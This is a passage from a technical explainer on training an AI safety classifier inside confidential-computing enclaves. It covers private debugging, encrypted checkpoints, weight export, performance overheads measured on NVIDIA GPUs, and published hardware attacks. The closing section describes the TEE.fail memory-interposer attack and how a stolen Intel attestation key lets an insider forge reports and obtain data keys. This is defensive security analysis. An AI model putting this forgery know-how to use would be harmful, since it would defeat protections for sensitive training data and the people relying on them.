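Suppose the training error becomes "not a number" at step 1,204. An engineer would normally print the batch to inspect it. In the confidential run, the engineer gets an error code, the step number, and a random identifier and length for each of the 32 prompts. One prompt has a length of zero. It had contained only a name, which the cleaning program deleted, and the training program then divided by the number of remaining tokens. The engineer can fix the bug without reading anyone's data.

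A bug that depends on the wording of a prompt is much harder to find this way. Engineers can try to reproduce it with invented prompts in a debug guest, which never receives the real keys. Tinfoil (2026), a company that rents out TEEs, offers such a debug mode in an isolated environment. If engineers can't reproduce the bug, the program can encrypt a full crash report so that neither of two reviewers can open it alone. The program must also catch ordinary error messages before they reach the log, since software libraries often include in them the input that caused the error.

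Developers also need to keep debugging separate from real data after the software is finished. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a breach at Phala, a company that runs finished models in TEEs. The affected server was running in a developer bypass mode, and the attack also involved a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. In the hypothetical run, the release rule already refuses a guest in debug mode, and the monitoring system should receive only the five numbers and the error codes.

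### Encrypted checkpoints and recovery after a crash

A checkpoint needs the master weights and the two running averages, which take up 96 gigabytes at 12 bytes per weight. It can leave out the gradients and the 16-bit weights, because the program can recreate them. It also needs a short record of the current step, the order of the prompts and the state of the random number generator. The GPU sends this data to the guest over the encrypted PCIe path. The guest decrypts it in private memory, encrypts it again with a checkpoint key, and writes it to the host's disk.

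The checkpoint key has to outlast the guest. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that the key protecting a guest's memory is temporary, so anything that must survive a restart needs a long-lived secret that different machines can share. In this run, the guest creates a new key for each checkpoint, and the key service wraps it.

Using one key for every checkpoint would be risky. AES-GCM, the encryption method described earlier, is safe only if the program never uses the same key and IV for two different messages. If it does, then

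C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

and anyone holding both encrypted files can combine them to cancel out the encryption, leaving a mixture of the two originals. A crash makes this mistake easy. The restarted program may reset its message counter along with everything else, then encrypt different weights under the same IVs. AES-GCM also has a limit of about 69 gigabytes for a single message, which is less than one checkpoint. The program therefore has to split the file into numbered pieces, and include each number in the authentication tag so that the host can't rearrange them.

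Encryption doesn't prevent the host from supplying an old checkpoint after a crash. An administrator might do this to undo a correction, for example. The guest can guard against it by computing

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ k ‖ H(Cₖ))

for each checkpoint, where Cₖ is the k-th encrypted file. It sends hₖ to the key service, which remembers the latest value. After a crash, the host starts a new guest, and the key service gives that guest the latest value and the matching key once attestation succeeds. An older file won't match. The order of events matters here too. The guest should finish writing a checkpoint before it registers the new value, and keep the previous file until the key service confirms. If it registers first and then crashes, the key service will expect a file that doesn't exist.

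For an 80-minute run, the developer could reasonably save no checkpoints and restart after a crash. A crash would waste at most 80 minutes, and there would be no 96-gigabyte files to protect. Checkpoints make more sense for runs that last days. Once such a run ends, the key service can destroy the checkpoint keys, which makes every copy of the checkpoints unreadable, including forgotten ones.

### Evaluation

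An evaluation program, also running inside a TEE, tests the finished classifier on the 5,000 held-out prompts. For each category of harm, it reports how many dangerous prompts the classifier missed and how many harmless ones it blocked. It should merge very small categories, because a line reading "missed one of two" under the name of a rare pathogen would reveal that the test set contains two dangerous prompts about that pathogen.

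Error rates alone aren't enough to decide whether a classifier is fit for use. If half of 5,000 test prompts are dangerous, a miss rate of 4 per cent means 100 missed prompts, and it matters whether these are borderline questions or detailed requests for a weapon. Two authorised reviewers could read all 100 in an afternoon and describe the pattern to the engineers without sharing the prompts.

The same arrangement could help outside auditors. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) points out that anyone can test a frontier model through its public interface, but developers heavily restrict deeper access, such as to its activations. With a classifier inside a TEE, an auditor's program could examine the activations directly and release only agreed scores. The developer's approvers would have to review that program as carefully as the training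 code, since it could read the weights.

### Exporting the weights to serving

After evaluation, the guest discards the optimiser state and exports the 16-bit weights as a 16-gigabyte file, encrypted with a new key. The machines that will run the classifier on live traffic must pass attestation to get that key. NVIDIA's reference architecture for confidential containers releases the keys for finished models this way, but it doesn't protect against flaws in the serving software.

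If the developer runs the classifier on ordinary servers instead, the server administrators can copy the weights out of memory. The TEE will still have protected the prompts during training, so a developer might accept unprotected serving at first. The export rule would then have to allow ordinary servers explicitly, because a rule that permits only approved TEEs would block the key's release.

A proposed standard called Weight Custody Manifest deals with the handover. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, designed it for developers who send models to customers (Help Net Security, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, 2026). The developer signs a list of conditions, and a key broker releases the decryption key only to a machine that meets them. The developer can later withdraw access. Within one company, the safety team could act as the developer and the serving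 team as the customer.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers. The public test suite has 91 checks, but they test only the logic, using synthetic evidence and skipping the GPU's cryptographic verification, so a developer who passes them all still has to test the hardware. Like other attestation schemes, the standard fails if an attacker has extracted a chip's signing key.

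### Retraining when the policy changes

Suppose the developer decides that the classifier should allow questions about the history of chemical weapons. Some prompts labelled "unsafe" should now be labelled "safe", but nobody can search the data set for them. A model that takes its policy as input can do the search inside the TEE. It classifies each prompt under the old policy and the new one, and reviewers read only the prompts where the two results differ.

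People should still make the final decision. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3 per cent when applying several policies at once, the smaller one scored 43.6 per cent, and OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner scored 52.2 per cent. An answer counts only if it matches the reference labels for every policy, so a model that was right 86 per cent of the time on each of five independent policies would score about 47 per cent. Even a model that accurate would miss many of the prompts that need new labels, so reviewers should also check a random sample of the prompts it does not flag.

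For a policy that changes every week, the developer might deploy gpt-oss-safeguard instead, which would avoid retraining but probably be less accurate. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk about OpenAI's work on private safety systems, Tetali lists software updates and incidents among the unsolved problems. Both would arise if someone reported a new jailbreak on a Friday evening, because the developer would need label reviewers, and perhaps code approvers, at short notice.

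### Workshop Labs' private training service

Workshop Labs has built a service that resembles much of the hypothetical run, though for a different purpose. Customers send it sensitive data for fine-tuning large open models, and the company designed the system so that its own staff can't read the data. Tinfoil, which supplies the infrastructure, describes how the service and its infrastructure work together.

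Workshop Labs packages each program as a container and identifies it by its hash. When it publishes a new version, Tinfoil's system adds a record to Sigstore, a public log of software releases. The container runs in a confidential virtual machine with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, and can use up to eight H200 or B200 GPUs. Nobody can log in remotely. Each time a customer connects, software on their side checks the attestation against the public log and refuses the connection if the two don't match. The customer's data enters the TEE encrypted, and the fine-tuning happens there.

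Workshop Labs runs its login system and its serving software in the same kind of container as its training jobs. If only the training job ran in a TEE, the data would be exposed in whatever program received it first. A developer copying the design for a safety classifier would also need to protect the collection and labelling programs.

Tinfoil writes that the finished weights "never leave" the TEE, which probably means that they never leave unencrypted, as in the export step above. Encrypted copies almost certainly do leave, because a TEE loses the contents of its memory when it shuts down, and a customer who wants to use the model next month needs a stored copy.

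The service is the best available evidence that a small company can offer confidential fine-tuning as a product. However, this evidence comes from a supplier promoting its own platform, and the praise the supplier quotes for easy deployment is from Workshop Labs' co-founder, Rudolf Laine. The service avoids some of the hardest parts of training a safety model, because its customers can read their own data and so can correct labels and investigate strange results themselves. In the hypothetical run, most of the people responsible for the classifier can't do either.

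### Several data owners and one GPU

In a larger organisation, the biology, cybersecurity and child safety teams might each hold prompts that the other teams aren't allowed to read. In *GPU Travelling*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2025) built a system in which several data owners train one model together. Each owner keeps its data in its own confidential virtual machine. Another virtual machine, the orchestrator, runs the training program and holds no data of its own. The owners inspect the orchestrator's code and check its attestation before they take part.

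Instead of sending their data to the orchestrator, the owners take turns using its GPU:

1. The orchestrator erases the previous owner's data from a buffer in the GPU's memory.
2. The orchestrator exports the GPU's encryption keys, and the host reroutes the GPU's PCIe connection to the next owner's virtual machine.
3. That owner receives the keys, copies its data into the buffer and hands the keys back.
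4. The host reconnects the GPU to the orchestrator, which changes the keys and trains on the new data.

The model stays in the GPU's memory throughout. A confidential GPU normally resets when it moves between virtual machines, so Zhao and colleagues had to modify the host's Linux kernel and NVIDIA's open-source driver. The change of keys in step 4 protects the owners from one another. An owner who kept the old keys and got the next owner's encrypted traffic from a dishonest administrator couldn't decrypt it. If the administrator blocks the command that changes the keys, the orchestrator stops because it gets no confirmation.

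Zhao and colleagues tested GPU Travelling with an H100 and Intel TDX. Moving the GPU to an owner and back took about 0.3 seconds. Loading 512 mebibytes took just under a second in total, compared with 4.4 seconds over an encrypted network connection of around one gigabit per second. The advantage grew on slower networks and disappeared for very small loads. In a more realistic test, they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, for about 1,230 seconds. GPU Travelling cut loading time from 7.3 seconds to 1 second, saving about half a per cent of the run.

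Such savings don't matter for a safety classifier with 100 megabytes of prompts, since 128 mebibytes took 1.7 seconds over the network and 0.5 seconds with GPU Travelling in the same tests. The design also has a serious drawback for this purpose, because an owner can read and change the model in the GPU's memory while holding the GPU. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, but they aimed to protect the data sets, and they leave to other research what an owner could learn about other people's data from the model. In the hypothetical run, one dishonest person on the biology team could copy the unfinished classifier or damage it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that NVIDIA could change the GPU's firmware to limit each owner to the data buffer.

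Until then, the teams would do better to encrypt their prompts separately and let the key service release all the keys to one attested training guest. No team could read another's prompts or access the weights, and the transfer would take about a second longer.

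## What confidential training costs in speed and engineering

The 80-minute estimate for fine-tuning the 8-billion-weight classifier didn't include any slowdown from confidential mode. On real servers with eight GPUs, companies have reported that training takes between 9 and 48 per cent longer. A university emulation found a slowdown of more than 40 times in one case, but its method doesn't match how current NVIDIA hardware works. A classifier that trains on one GPU avoids much of the slowdown and probably takes only a few per cent longer, though nobody appears to have published a measurement of this.

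### What confidential mode slows down

Arithmetic runs at almost full speed in confidential training, because the GPU works on unencrypted data in its own memory. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested this on an NVIDIA B300 attached to an Intel TDX virtual machine. Large matrix multiplications, which make up most of the work in training, ran at 99.8 per cent of normal speed. A chain of 96,000 of them took 7.04 seconds instead of 7.03. In a separate test, access to GPU memory was about 9 per cent slower. Both authors work for Phala, which sells confidential AI services, and most of their figures come from single runs.

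Transfers between the CPU and the GPU slow down much more. In the same tests, the speed of copying data into the GPU fell from 55.5 to 11.3 gigabytes a second. The CPU has to encrypt the data in software, and all the copies in one CUDA context (a program's session with the GPU) share a small pool of secure channels. Starting 16 small copies at once therefore took as long as doing them one after another. Programs also often request that a copy run in the background while they do other work. They can still make this request in confidential mode, but it has no effect and the program waits for the copy to finish.

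The CPU also has to launch each kernel, a small program that runs on the GPU, and one training step can involve thousands of launches. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid found that a launch on a single B200 took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.5 outside it. On an eight-GPU machine, the launch time rose to about 31 microseconds. Verma and Drean saw a similar jump between one GPU and several on Blackwell, which they couldn't explain. They traced most of the overhead to setup work that happens before any encryption.

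A program can avoid most of this slowdown with a CUDA graph, which records a sequence of launches once and replays it with a single command. Asad and Grunseid imitated a language model generating text, with about 181 launches per step. Confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long when the CPU sent every launch separately, but only 1.04 times as long with a graph. Graphs generally need every step to have the same shape, and padding each prompt to 512 tokens would ensure this. The padding would also hide the prompts' lengths from the host.

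Confidential training also slows communication between GPUs that share a training run. Verma and Drean measured a fixed delay of 10 to 15 microseconds for each small exchange on Blackwell, and 9 to 13 on Hopper. Hopper doesn't encrypt the links between its GPUs, so encryption can't be the main cause of that delay. Large transfers slowed comparatively little, running at 89 per cent of their normal speed on Blackwell and 94 per cent on Hopper.

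### How GPUs combine their gradients

In data parallelism, each GPU trains its own copy of the model, and the GPUs usually combine their gradients with ring all-reduce.

Suppose three GPUs each hold a gradient of three numbers, and all of them need the total for each position. Each GPU sends numbers only to the next one in the ring (A to B, B to C, C to A). The bold numbers have just changed:

| Stage | GPU A | GPU B | GPU C |
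|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 |
| After exchange 1 | 1, 2, **12** | **5**, 5, 6 | 7, **13**, 9 |
| After exchange 2 | 1, **15**, 12 | 5, 5, **18** | **12**, 13, 9 |
| After exchange 3 | **12**, 15, 12 | 5, **15**, 18 | 12, 13, **18** |
| After exchange 4 | 12, 15, **18** | **12**, 15, 18 | 12, **15**, 18 |

In the first two exchanges, each GPU adds the number it receives to its own. Each GPU then has one finished total, and the GPUs pass these totals around the ring in the last two exchanges. Dividing by three gives the average gradient. A real gradient has billions of numbers, so the GPUs pass large chunks instead of single numbers.

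With n GPUs, the ring takes 2(n − 1) exchanges. If the GPUs encrypt their traffic, each of them encrypts one message and decrypts another every time, which makes 4(n − 1) cryptographic operations. PyTorch, a widely used training framework, also divides the gradient into k buckets and starts an all-reduce for each bucket as soon as it is full. The GPUs can then communicate while they are still computing the rest of the gradient. This normally saves time, but it raises the number of cryptographic operations per GPU to

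4k(n − 1)

for each training step. With four GPUs, a small image model with 5 buckets needs 60 operations. GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019 with 142 buckets, needs 1,704.

### The 41-fold slowdown

Those two examples come from *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, by Lee, Wang and colleagues at the University of Southern California. They tested six image and language models. With four GPUs, a training step took on average 8.68 times as long with TEEs as without, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. With eight GPUs, the average rose to 16 times.

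Verma and Drean, who work for Tinfoil, say that this study used "emulated drivers", and the paper's description of its method confirms this. NVIDIA had not released drivers for confidential training on several GPUs in one virtual machine, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption programs and ran them on the GPUs alongside the training.

In a check against one real H100 in confidential mode, the emulation's training times differed by 1.3 per cent on average for BERT and GPT-2, and by up to 16 per cent for the image models. Because the check used a single GPU, it couldn't test the emulation of gradient exchange between GPUs, which caused most of the slowdown.

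Real hardware handles this traffic differently from Lee and colleagues' programs, which had to encrypt it on the GPUs' general-purpose processors. Hopper's eight-GPU mode leaves it unencrypted, and Blackwell encrypts it with dedicated circuits. GPT-2-XL was also an extreme case, because each GPU trained on only one example per step and so did little arithmetic before the GPUs exchanged gigabytes of gradients.

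The study is more useful for showing how to reduce the slowdown. When Lee and colleagues raised PyTorch's bucket size for GPT-2-XL, the number of transfers fell from 145 to 9. Each transfer took 1.6 times as long to encrypt, so total encryption time fell by about 90 per cent (9 × 1.6 is 14.4, compared with 145). On four GPUs, the slowdown dropped from 41.6 times to 3.03 times. Doubling the bucket size again removed only one more transfer and made each one much slower.

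Fully sharded data parallelism divides the model among the GPUs instead of giving each a copy. It needed only five exchanges per step for GPT-2-XL, and training on two GPUs took 21 per cent longer. This result was also emulated, but it is close to what companies have since measured on real machines.

### Measurements on real eight-GPU servers

Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai trained two of the company's models on eight B200s with Megatron, NVIDIA's library for training large models. The company has a commercial interest in reporting a small slowdown. The first model has 41 billion weights, and each training step took 13 per cent longer in confidential mode (15.8 seconds, up from 13.95). The second has about 43 billion weights but uses only some of them for each token, and its steps took 11 per cent longer.

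Asad and Grunseid also trained the 41-billion-weight model with FP8, a format that does some of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. With FP8, steps took 24 per cent longer in confidential mode than outside it. They attribute this to FP8 shortening the arithmetic, so that communication takes up a larger part of a shorter step. Their figures don't support this, because even outside confidential mode FP8 steps took 14.5 seconds, longer than 16-bit steps. The fixed overhead of the extra small operations FP8 needs to keep numbers within range may be a better explanation. Either way, a developer has no reason to choose FP8 for a confidential run if it is slower than the 16-bit format in both modes.

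The paper attributes the whole training slowdown to encrypted communication between GPUs, which is probably too strong. In its separate communication test, the speed of an all-reduce fell from 185 gigabytes a second to 156, a loss nearer 16 per cent than the 10 per cent the paper reports. Even so, the lower speed alone could lengthen a step by 13 per cent only if about 70 per cent of an ordinary step were spent waiting for such exchanges. Fixed delays for launches and exchanges probably account for some of the slowdown.

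Verma and Drean measured larger losses. They used NVIDIA's NeMo AutoModel software to train Google's Gemma 4 31B on eight H200s and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s. Full fine-tuning lost 18.0 per cent of its throughput (the amount of training done per second) with Gemma and 21.0 per cent with Llama. LoRA lost 32.3 per cent with Gemma and 29.7 per cent with Llama. They ran each test only once in each mode and took the median speed after a warm-up, typically measured over 80 to 100 steps, so small differences between these figures mean little. Tinfoil has an interest in reporting small losses, which makes these results more credible.

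Workshop Labs reported that confidential training added 11 minutes to a two-hour run, or about 9 per cent. Workshop Labs runs its private training service on Tinfoil's platform, so its figure and Verma and Drean's don't come from independent suppliers. Verma and Drean mention earlier measurements with Workshop Labs on Hopper machines, using a large open model called Kimi K2-Thinking, and the 11 minutes may come from that work. This total doesn't separate startup time from the time lost in each step.

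### The results on one scale

A 20 per cent loss of throughput adds more time to a run than a 20 per cent longer step does. If a run takes time T, losing a fraction L of throughput makes it take T / (1 − L), while making each step longer by a fraction s makes it take T × (1 + s). A 120-minute run would therefore take 120 / 0.703 = 171 minutes with Llama's 29.7 per cent throughput loss under LoRA, and 120 × 1.13 = 136 minutes with the 13 per cent longer step.

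| Measurement | Hardware | Reported result | A two-hour run would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop Labs | Tinfoil's platform | 11 extra minutes | 2 h 11 min |
| Asad and Grunseid, 43-billion-weight model | 8 × B200 | Steps 11% longer | 2 h 13 min |
| Asad and Grunseid, 41-billion-weight model | 8 × B200 | Steps 13% longer | 2 h 16 min |
| Verma and Drean, Gemma, full fine-tuning | 8 × H200 | 18.0% less throughput | 2 h 26 min |
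| Asad and Grunseid, 41-billion-weight model, FP8 | 8 × B200 | Steps 24% longer | 2 h 29 min |
| Verma and Drean, Llama, full fine-tuning | 8 × B300 | 21.0% less throughput | 2 h 32 min |
| Verma and Drean, Llama, LoRA | 8 × B300 | 29.7% less throughput | 2 h 51 min |
| Verma and Drean, Gemma, LoRA | 8 × H200 | 32.3% less throughput | 2 h 57 min |
| Lee and colleagues, GPT-2-XL, large buckets | 4 GPUs, emulated | 3.03 times as long | 6 h 4 min |
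| Lee and colleagues, average of six models | 4 GPUs, emulated | 8.68 times as long | 17 h 22 min |
| Lee and colleagues, GPT-2-XL, default buckets | 4 GPUs, emulated | 41.6 times as long | 3 days 11 h |

Emulation explains the last three rows. The differences among the other rows are harder to explain, because nobody has published results for the same model in both Asad and Grunseid's setup and Verma and Drean's. One reason is probably the amount of work in each step. Asad and Grunseid's 41-billion-weight model did about 14 seconds of work per step, which is long enough to absorb fixed delays. But their other model took only about 2 seconds per step and still lost slightly less speed, so step length can't be the whole explanation. Their training software may also combine small operations into larger ones more effectively, and so need fewer launches.

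Confidential computing can slow faster GPUs by a larger percentage. Yin and Wang found that the same inference software lost about 10 per cent of its speed on an RTX Pro 6000 and about 26 per cent on a B300. The B300 did the arithmetic much faster, but the path between the CPU and the GPU was no faster. A developer who buys new GPUs should therefore measure the slowdown again.

### Why LoRA loses more

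Verma and Drean found that LoRA lost more speed in confidential mode than full fine-tuning did, with both models. This suggests that fixed overheads matter more than the volume of encrypted traffic, because LoRA trains few weights and so leaves the GPUs fewer gradients to exchange. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025), a study of ordinary GPUs, found LoRA more than ten times as efficient as full training, partly for that reason.

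A LoRA step does roughly a third less arithmetic than a full fine-tuning step because it skips the gradients for the frozen weights. It still works backwards through the layers to compute the error passed to earlier ones. The CPU still has to launch the work for every layer, so the same delays take up a larger part of a shorter step.

LoRA also adds small operations. *LoRAFusion* (2025) found that, in a layer with these additions on ordinary GPUs, the original matrix multiplication took only about 60 per cent of the running time, and changing the rank from 16 to 32 made little difference. Most of the extra time went on moving data within the GPU's memory, which confidential mode hardly affects, but each added operation also needs a launch unless the software merges it with another.

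These percentages compare LoRA with and without confidential computing, so they don't mean that full fine-tuning is faster. A LoRA run that loses 30 per cent of its throughput may still finish well before a full run that loses 20 per cent. Larger batches should help because they put more arithmetic into each step. On an 80-gigabyte H100, LoRA also keeps the classifier on one GPU, which avoids the delays between GPUs.

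### What is known about one GPU

Most single-GPU measurements cover inference. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3.1 8B with one request at a time. In confidential mode, the model generated text 6.9 per cent more slowly on an H100 and 8.8 per cent more slowly on an H200. The 70B version slowed by almost nothing on the H100 and by 2.3 per cent on the H200. Several of the researchers work for Phala. Another works for io.net, a cloud company that helped fund the study.

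Other inference results are much worse. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that when requests arrived at a fixed rate, delays were about 21 per cent longer for Mistral-7B and 27 to 30 per cent longer for Qwen3-30B-A3B. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid found that Qwen3-8B lost 34 to 39 per cent of its throughput with standard software. After they changed the software, a different, larger model lost about 1 per cent or less in most tests.

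Much of that variation comes from how programs generate text. A language model produces one token at a time, and the CPU copies each token back from the GPU before preparing the next step. Outside confidential mode, this copy can run in the background. In confidential mode, the CPU waits for the copy to finish, and the GPU then waits for the CPU. The software changes move the copy to a separate worker so the rest of the program can continue.

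Training doesn't read back tokens, so it should mostly avoid this problem. It is more like the first stage of inference, in which the model processes a whole prompt at once, and Asad and Grunseid found almost no slowdown in the arithmetic there. A training program can still cause the same kind of wait by reading the error back to the CPU after every step. Adding up the errors on the GPU and reading the average every 100 steps prevents most of these waits, and is frequent enough for the restricted logs in the hypothetical run.

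For the 8-billion-weight classifier, a step would take about one second. If each step needs 5,000 launches and each launch takes 12 microseconds longer than usual, that adds 60 milliseconds, or 6 per cent, and would lengthen an 80-minute run to about 85 minutes. The actual slowdown could be smaller, since the CPU can queue launches while the GPU is busy. It could be larger if the program splits each batch into four to save memory, which would roughly quadruple the number of launches. Recomputing intermediate results also adds launches, but far fewer.

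This is only an estimate. Lee and colleagues cite earlier tests on one confidential H100 that included training image and recommendation models, and others that included parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes LoRA. There seems to be no public result for full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-weight language model on one GPU in confidential mode. A developer could measure this in an afternoon by training on invented prompts for a few hundred steps with confidential mode on, then off.

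### Moving data, weights and checkpoints

The classifier's training data is too small to cause delays. Fifty thousand prompts, each padded to 512 tokens at eight bytes per token, take up 205 megabytes. The program could copy them all into the GPU's memory at the start and choose its batches there, instead of transferring one at every step.

If the data set is too large for this, the program should avoid pinned memory, an area of the computer's memory that normally speeds up transfers. Verma and Drean found that transfers from pinned memory on a B300 fell from 55.7 gigabytes a second to between 4 and 11. Transfers from ordinary memory, which are usually slower, fell from 19.2 to 15.0 and so became the faster option. Many training programs use pinned memory, so an engineer may have to turn it off.

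Checkpoints are the largest transfers. Asad and Grunseid's B200 sent data to the CPU at about 10 gigabytes a second, so a 96-gigabyte checkpoint would take about 10 seconds to leave the GPU. Their paper also gives a speed of only 3.5 gigabytes a second for copying data into the GPU, and if checkpoints moved that slowly, each would take 27 seconds. The guest then has to encrypt the file again and write it to disk. If the GPU doesn't wait for those steps, a checkpoint every ten minutes would add between 2 and 5 per cent to the length of the run.

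Using several CUDA contexts can speed up copying encrypted data out of a GPU. Yin and Wang used several processes, each with its own context, and copied data out of one B300 at 40 gigabytes a second, compared with 12 for a single context. At the faster rate, the checkpoint would leave the GPU in 2.4 seconds. Asad and Grunseid found that adding CPU threads didn't help and concluded that encryption speeds up only with more GPUs, but their threads all ran within one context and so shared the same secure channels.

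Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) describes a loader that divides the weights of OpenAI's 120-billion-weight gpt-oss model among contexts that it has already set up. The loading time fell from 287 seconds to 8.4. For the classifier's 16-gigabyte starting model, even a slow loader would probably take only a minute or two, so a special loader would hardly be worth writing unless the developer restarts runs often.

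### Training across several servers

The published measurements cover no more than one server. Neither Asad and Grunseid nor Yin and Wang tested communication between servers. Lee and colleagues expect the CPUs' encryption to become the main bottleneck when training spans several servers, because gradients have to pass through a confidential virtual machine at each end.

Training the classifier on two servers with one B200 each would probably take more than two seconds per step, compared with about one second on a single B200. Each GPU could process half the batch in about half a second, but would then have to send and receive 16 gigabytes of gradients. At 10 gigabytes a second, this would take at least 1.6 seconds, even if data moved in both directions at once and the network itself caused no delay. LoRA's 42 megabytes of gradients would take only a few milliseconds.

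A developer who has outgrown one GPU should therefore use more GPUs in the same server first, but may not be free to choose how many. Hopper's multi-GPU confidential mode requires all eight GPUs in the server, even if the job needs only two. Yin and Wang report that a B300 server can be divided into groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs.

### Finding out why a run is slow

Confidential mode makes performance problems harder to investigate. Engineers normally use a profiler, which records how long each kernel takes and how busy each part of the GPU is. These records can reveal information about the data, so confidential mode turns off the GPU's performance counters. When Asad and Grunseid ran NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Systems, it recorded no GPU activity. It did record the CPU's requests to the GPU, which is how they found the slow launches.

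CUDA events, a standard way to time work on the GPU, sometimes gave negative durations. This can slow training, because some software times several versions of a kernel to find the fastest, and with unreliable timings it may keep a slow one. Asad and Grunseid solved this in their inference software by switching to another clock on the GPU. A team that trains with automatically tuned kernels may need to do the same.

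In one early test, Asad and Grunseid measured a 16 per cent slowdown on a job that was really only 2 per cent slower, because earlier programs had left the GPU in a bad state. After that, they restarted the machine before every measurement. An engineer who sees a confidential run slow down after a crash should try a restart before changing any code.

Most of the extra engineering work comes from these differences. NVIDIA's confidential mode runs existing programs unchanged, but they may be slow until someone adjusts how they copy data, launch work and choose kernels. On Blackwell, the loss of multicast may also make the software use slower versions of some combined operations. For an 80-minute classifier run, the engineers' time will probably cost more than the extra GPU time.

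NAND Research (2024), an analyst firm, describes a separate H100 setting, called CC-DevTools, that turns the performance counters back on. The firm says security remains similar to full confidential mode. But the counters were turned off to prevent leaks, so the key service shouldn't release real data keys to a machine in this setting. Engineers can tune the program there with invented prompts that match the real ones in length and batch size. Once the real run starts, they can use the log, which already records speed every 100 steps, to compare its speed with the test's.

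## How the hardware's guarantees have been broken

Researchers have broken the confidentiality, integrity and attestation guarantees of the Intel and AMD processors that confidential training depends on. Some attacks require attaching equipment to a server's memory, and the chip makers don't plan to fix most of these. Others require only a host administrator's software privileges, and the chip makers have patched most of them.

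### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues announced *TEE.fail*, the first interposer attack on DDR5, the type of memory in most current servers. An interposer sits between a memory module and the motherboard and lets someone observe the data passing through. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000, but theirs, built with second-hand equipment, cost less than $1,000. The attack needs administrator privileges as well as physical access, because it also involves modifying the host's operating system.

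The researchers looked for repeated values in the memory's ciphertext and used them to work out keys that programs inside the TEE were using at the time. They didn't recover the key that encrypts the memory itself.

The most damaging of these was Intel's Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the attestation key that signs a machine's reports. Anyone who has it can create their own attestation keys and use them to sign a report with any contents, even on a computer with no TEE. The key came from a fully updated machine that Intel's attestation system still rated as trustworthy.

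On an AMD Zen 5 server, Chuang and colleagues took a signing key from encryption software running inside a confidential virtual machine. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, the attack also extracted AMD's attestation keys, but Chuang and colleagues describe extracting only Intel's. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that Intel's SGX and TDX hold the attestation key in main memory, where an interposer can observe its use. AMD's security processor signs attestation reports with a key derived from fuses in the chip.

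The Intel key also undermined NVIDIA's confidential mode. The researchers presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own, then ran a programming notebook and a chatbot interface that passed NVIDIA's attestation with no TEE protection. They didn't need to break into a GPU, because the GPU report was genuine and the forged CPU report hid that it came from another machine.

Protecting Intel's attestation keys would have solved only part of the problem. In a separate test on Secret, a blockchain system, the researchers took an application's private key directly from its enclave and used it to obtain the network's master key. A training guest's memory also holds valuable keys, including those for the data set, the checkpoints and the GPU's encrypted traffic. Nobody appears to have extracted such keys this way, and the method might not work on them because they are a different kind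 from the signing and key-exchange keys in the tests.

The researchers told Intel about the attack in April 2025, NVIDIA in June and AMD in August, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption on existing processors with a microcode update.

### Why repeated ciphertext gives secrets away

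Intel's and AMD's server processors use deterministic memory encryption, which means that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext while the key stays the same. In simplified form, the processor computes

C = E_K(P ⊕ T_a) ⊕ T_a

where P is a block of data, K is the guest's key, and T_a is a value that depends only on the address, a. Nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next.

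Suppose that a program writes four labels, one after another, to address 100. The ciphertexts here are invented:

| Write | Label | Ciphertext at address 100 | Ciphertext if the program used address 200 | Address 100, with encryption that changes at every write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | 7F | 3B | 7F |
| 2 | Unsafe | C2 | 90 | A1 |
| 3 | Safe | 7F | 3B | 0E |
| 4 | Safe | 7F | 3B | D4 |

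Someone watching address 100 can see that writes 1, 3 and 4 are the same. If they know one of those labels, or that most prompts are safe, they can work out all four labels without the key. The last column contains nothing they can compare.

Real memory encryption works on 16-byte blocks, so an observer can spot a repeat only when a whole block matches. A block holds eight 16-bit weights, and matches would be rare during training because the weights keep changing. Padding is more of a problem because, if a program reuses one area of memory for every batch, blocks that contain only padding will look the same each time and may show where each prompt ends. Padding every prompt to 512 tokens hides its length from someone watching the PCIe link, but perhaps not from someone watching the memory.

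Keys can leak because signing software often handles a secret number in small pieces, using each piece to choose which entry to read from a short table. An observer who can match the ciphertexts learns the secret piece by piece. This attack works even on constant-time code, whose running time is designed not to depend on the secret.

The original SGX on PCs varied its encryption at every write and so resisted this type of attack. Intel gave up that protection when it brought SGX to servers and increased the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

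### What a forged report does to the release rule

An attacker with a stolen Intel key can meet all six conditions of the release rule in the earlier example. Suppose an insider copies the encrypted data set, buys a server, extracts its key and forges a report that the server is running version 14 of the training image. The signature is valid (S). Because the insider signs the report themselves, they can include the approved measurement (M), list the firmware as current (F) and debugging as off (D), and add a fresh nonce (N). The approvals are genuine (A), since two people did approve version 14.

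The key service would therefore encrypt the data key for a machine with no protection. The hash that ties the GPU's report to the CPU's doesn't help, because the insider can put any hash in the forged report.

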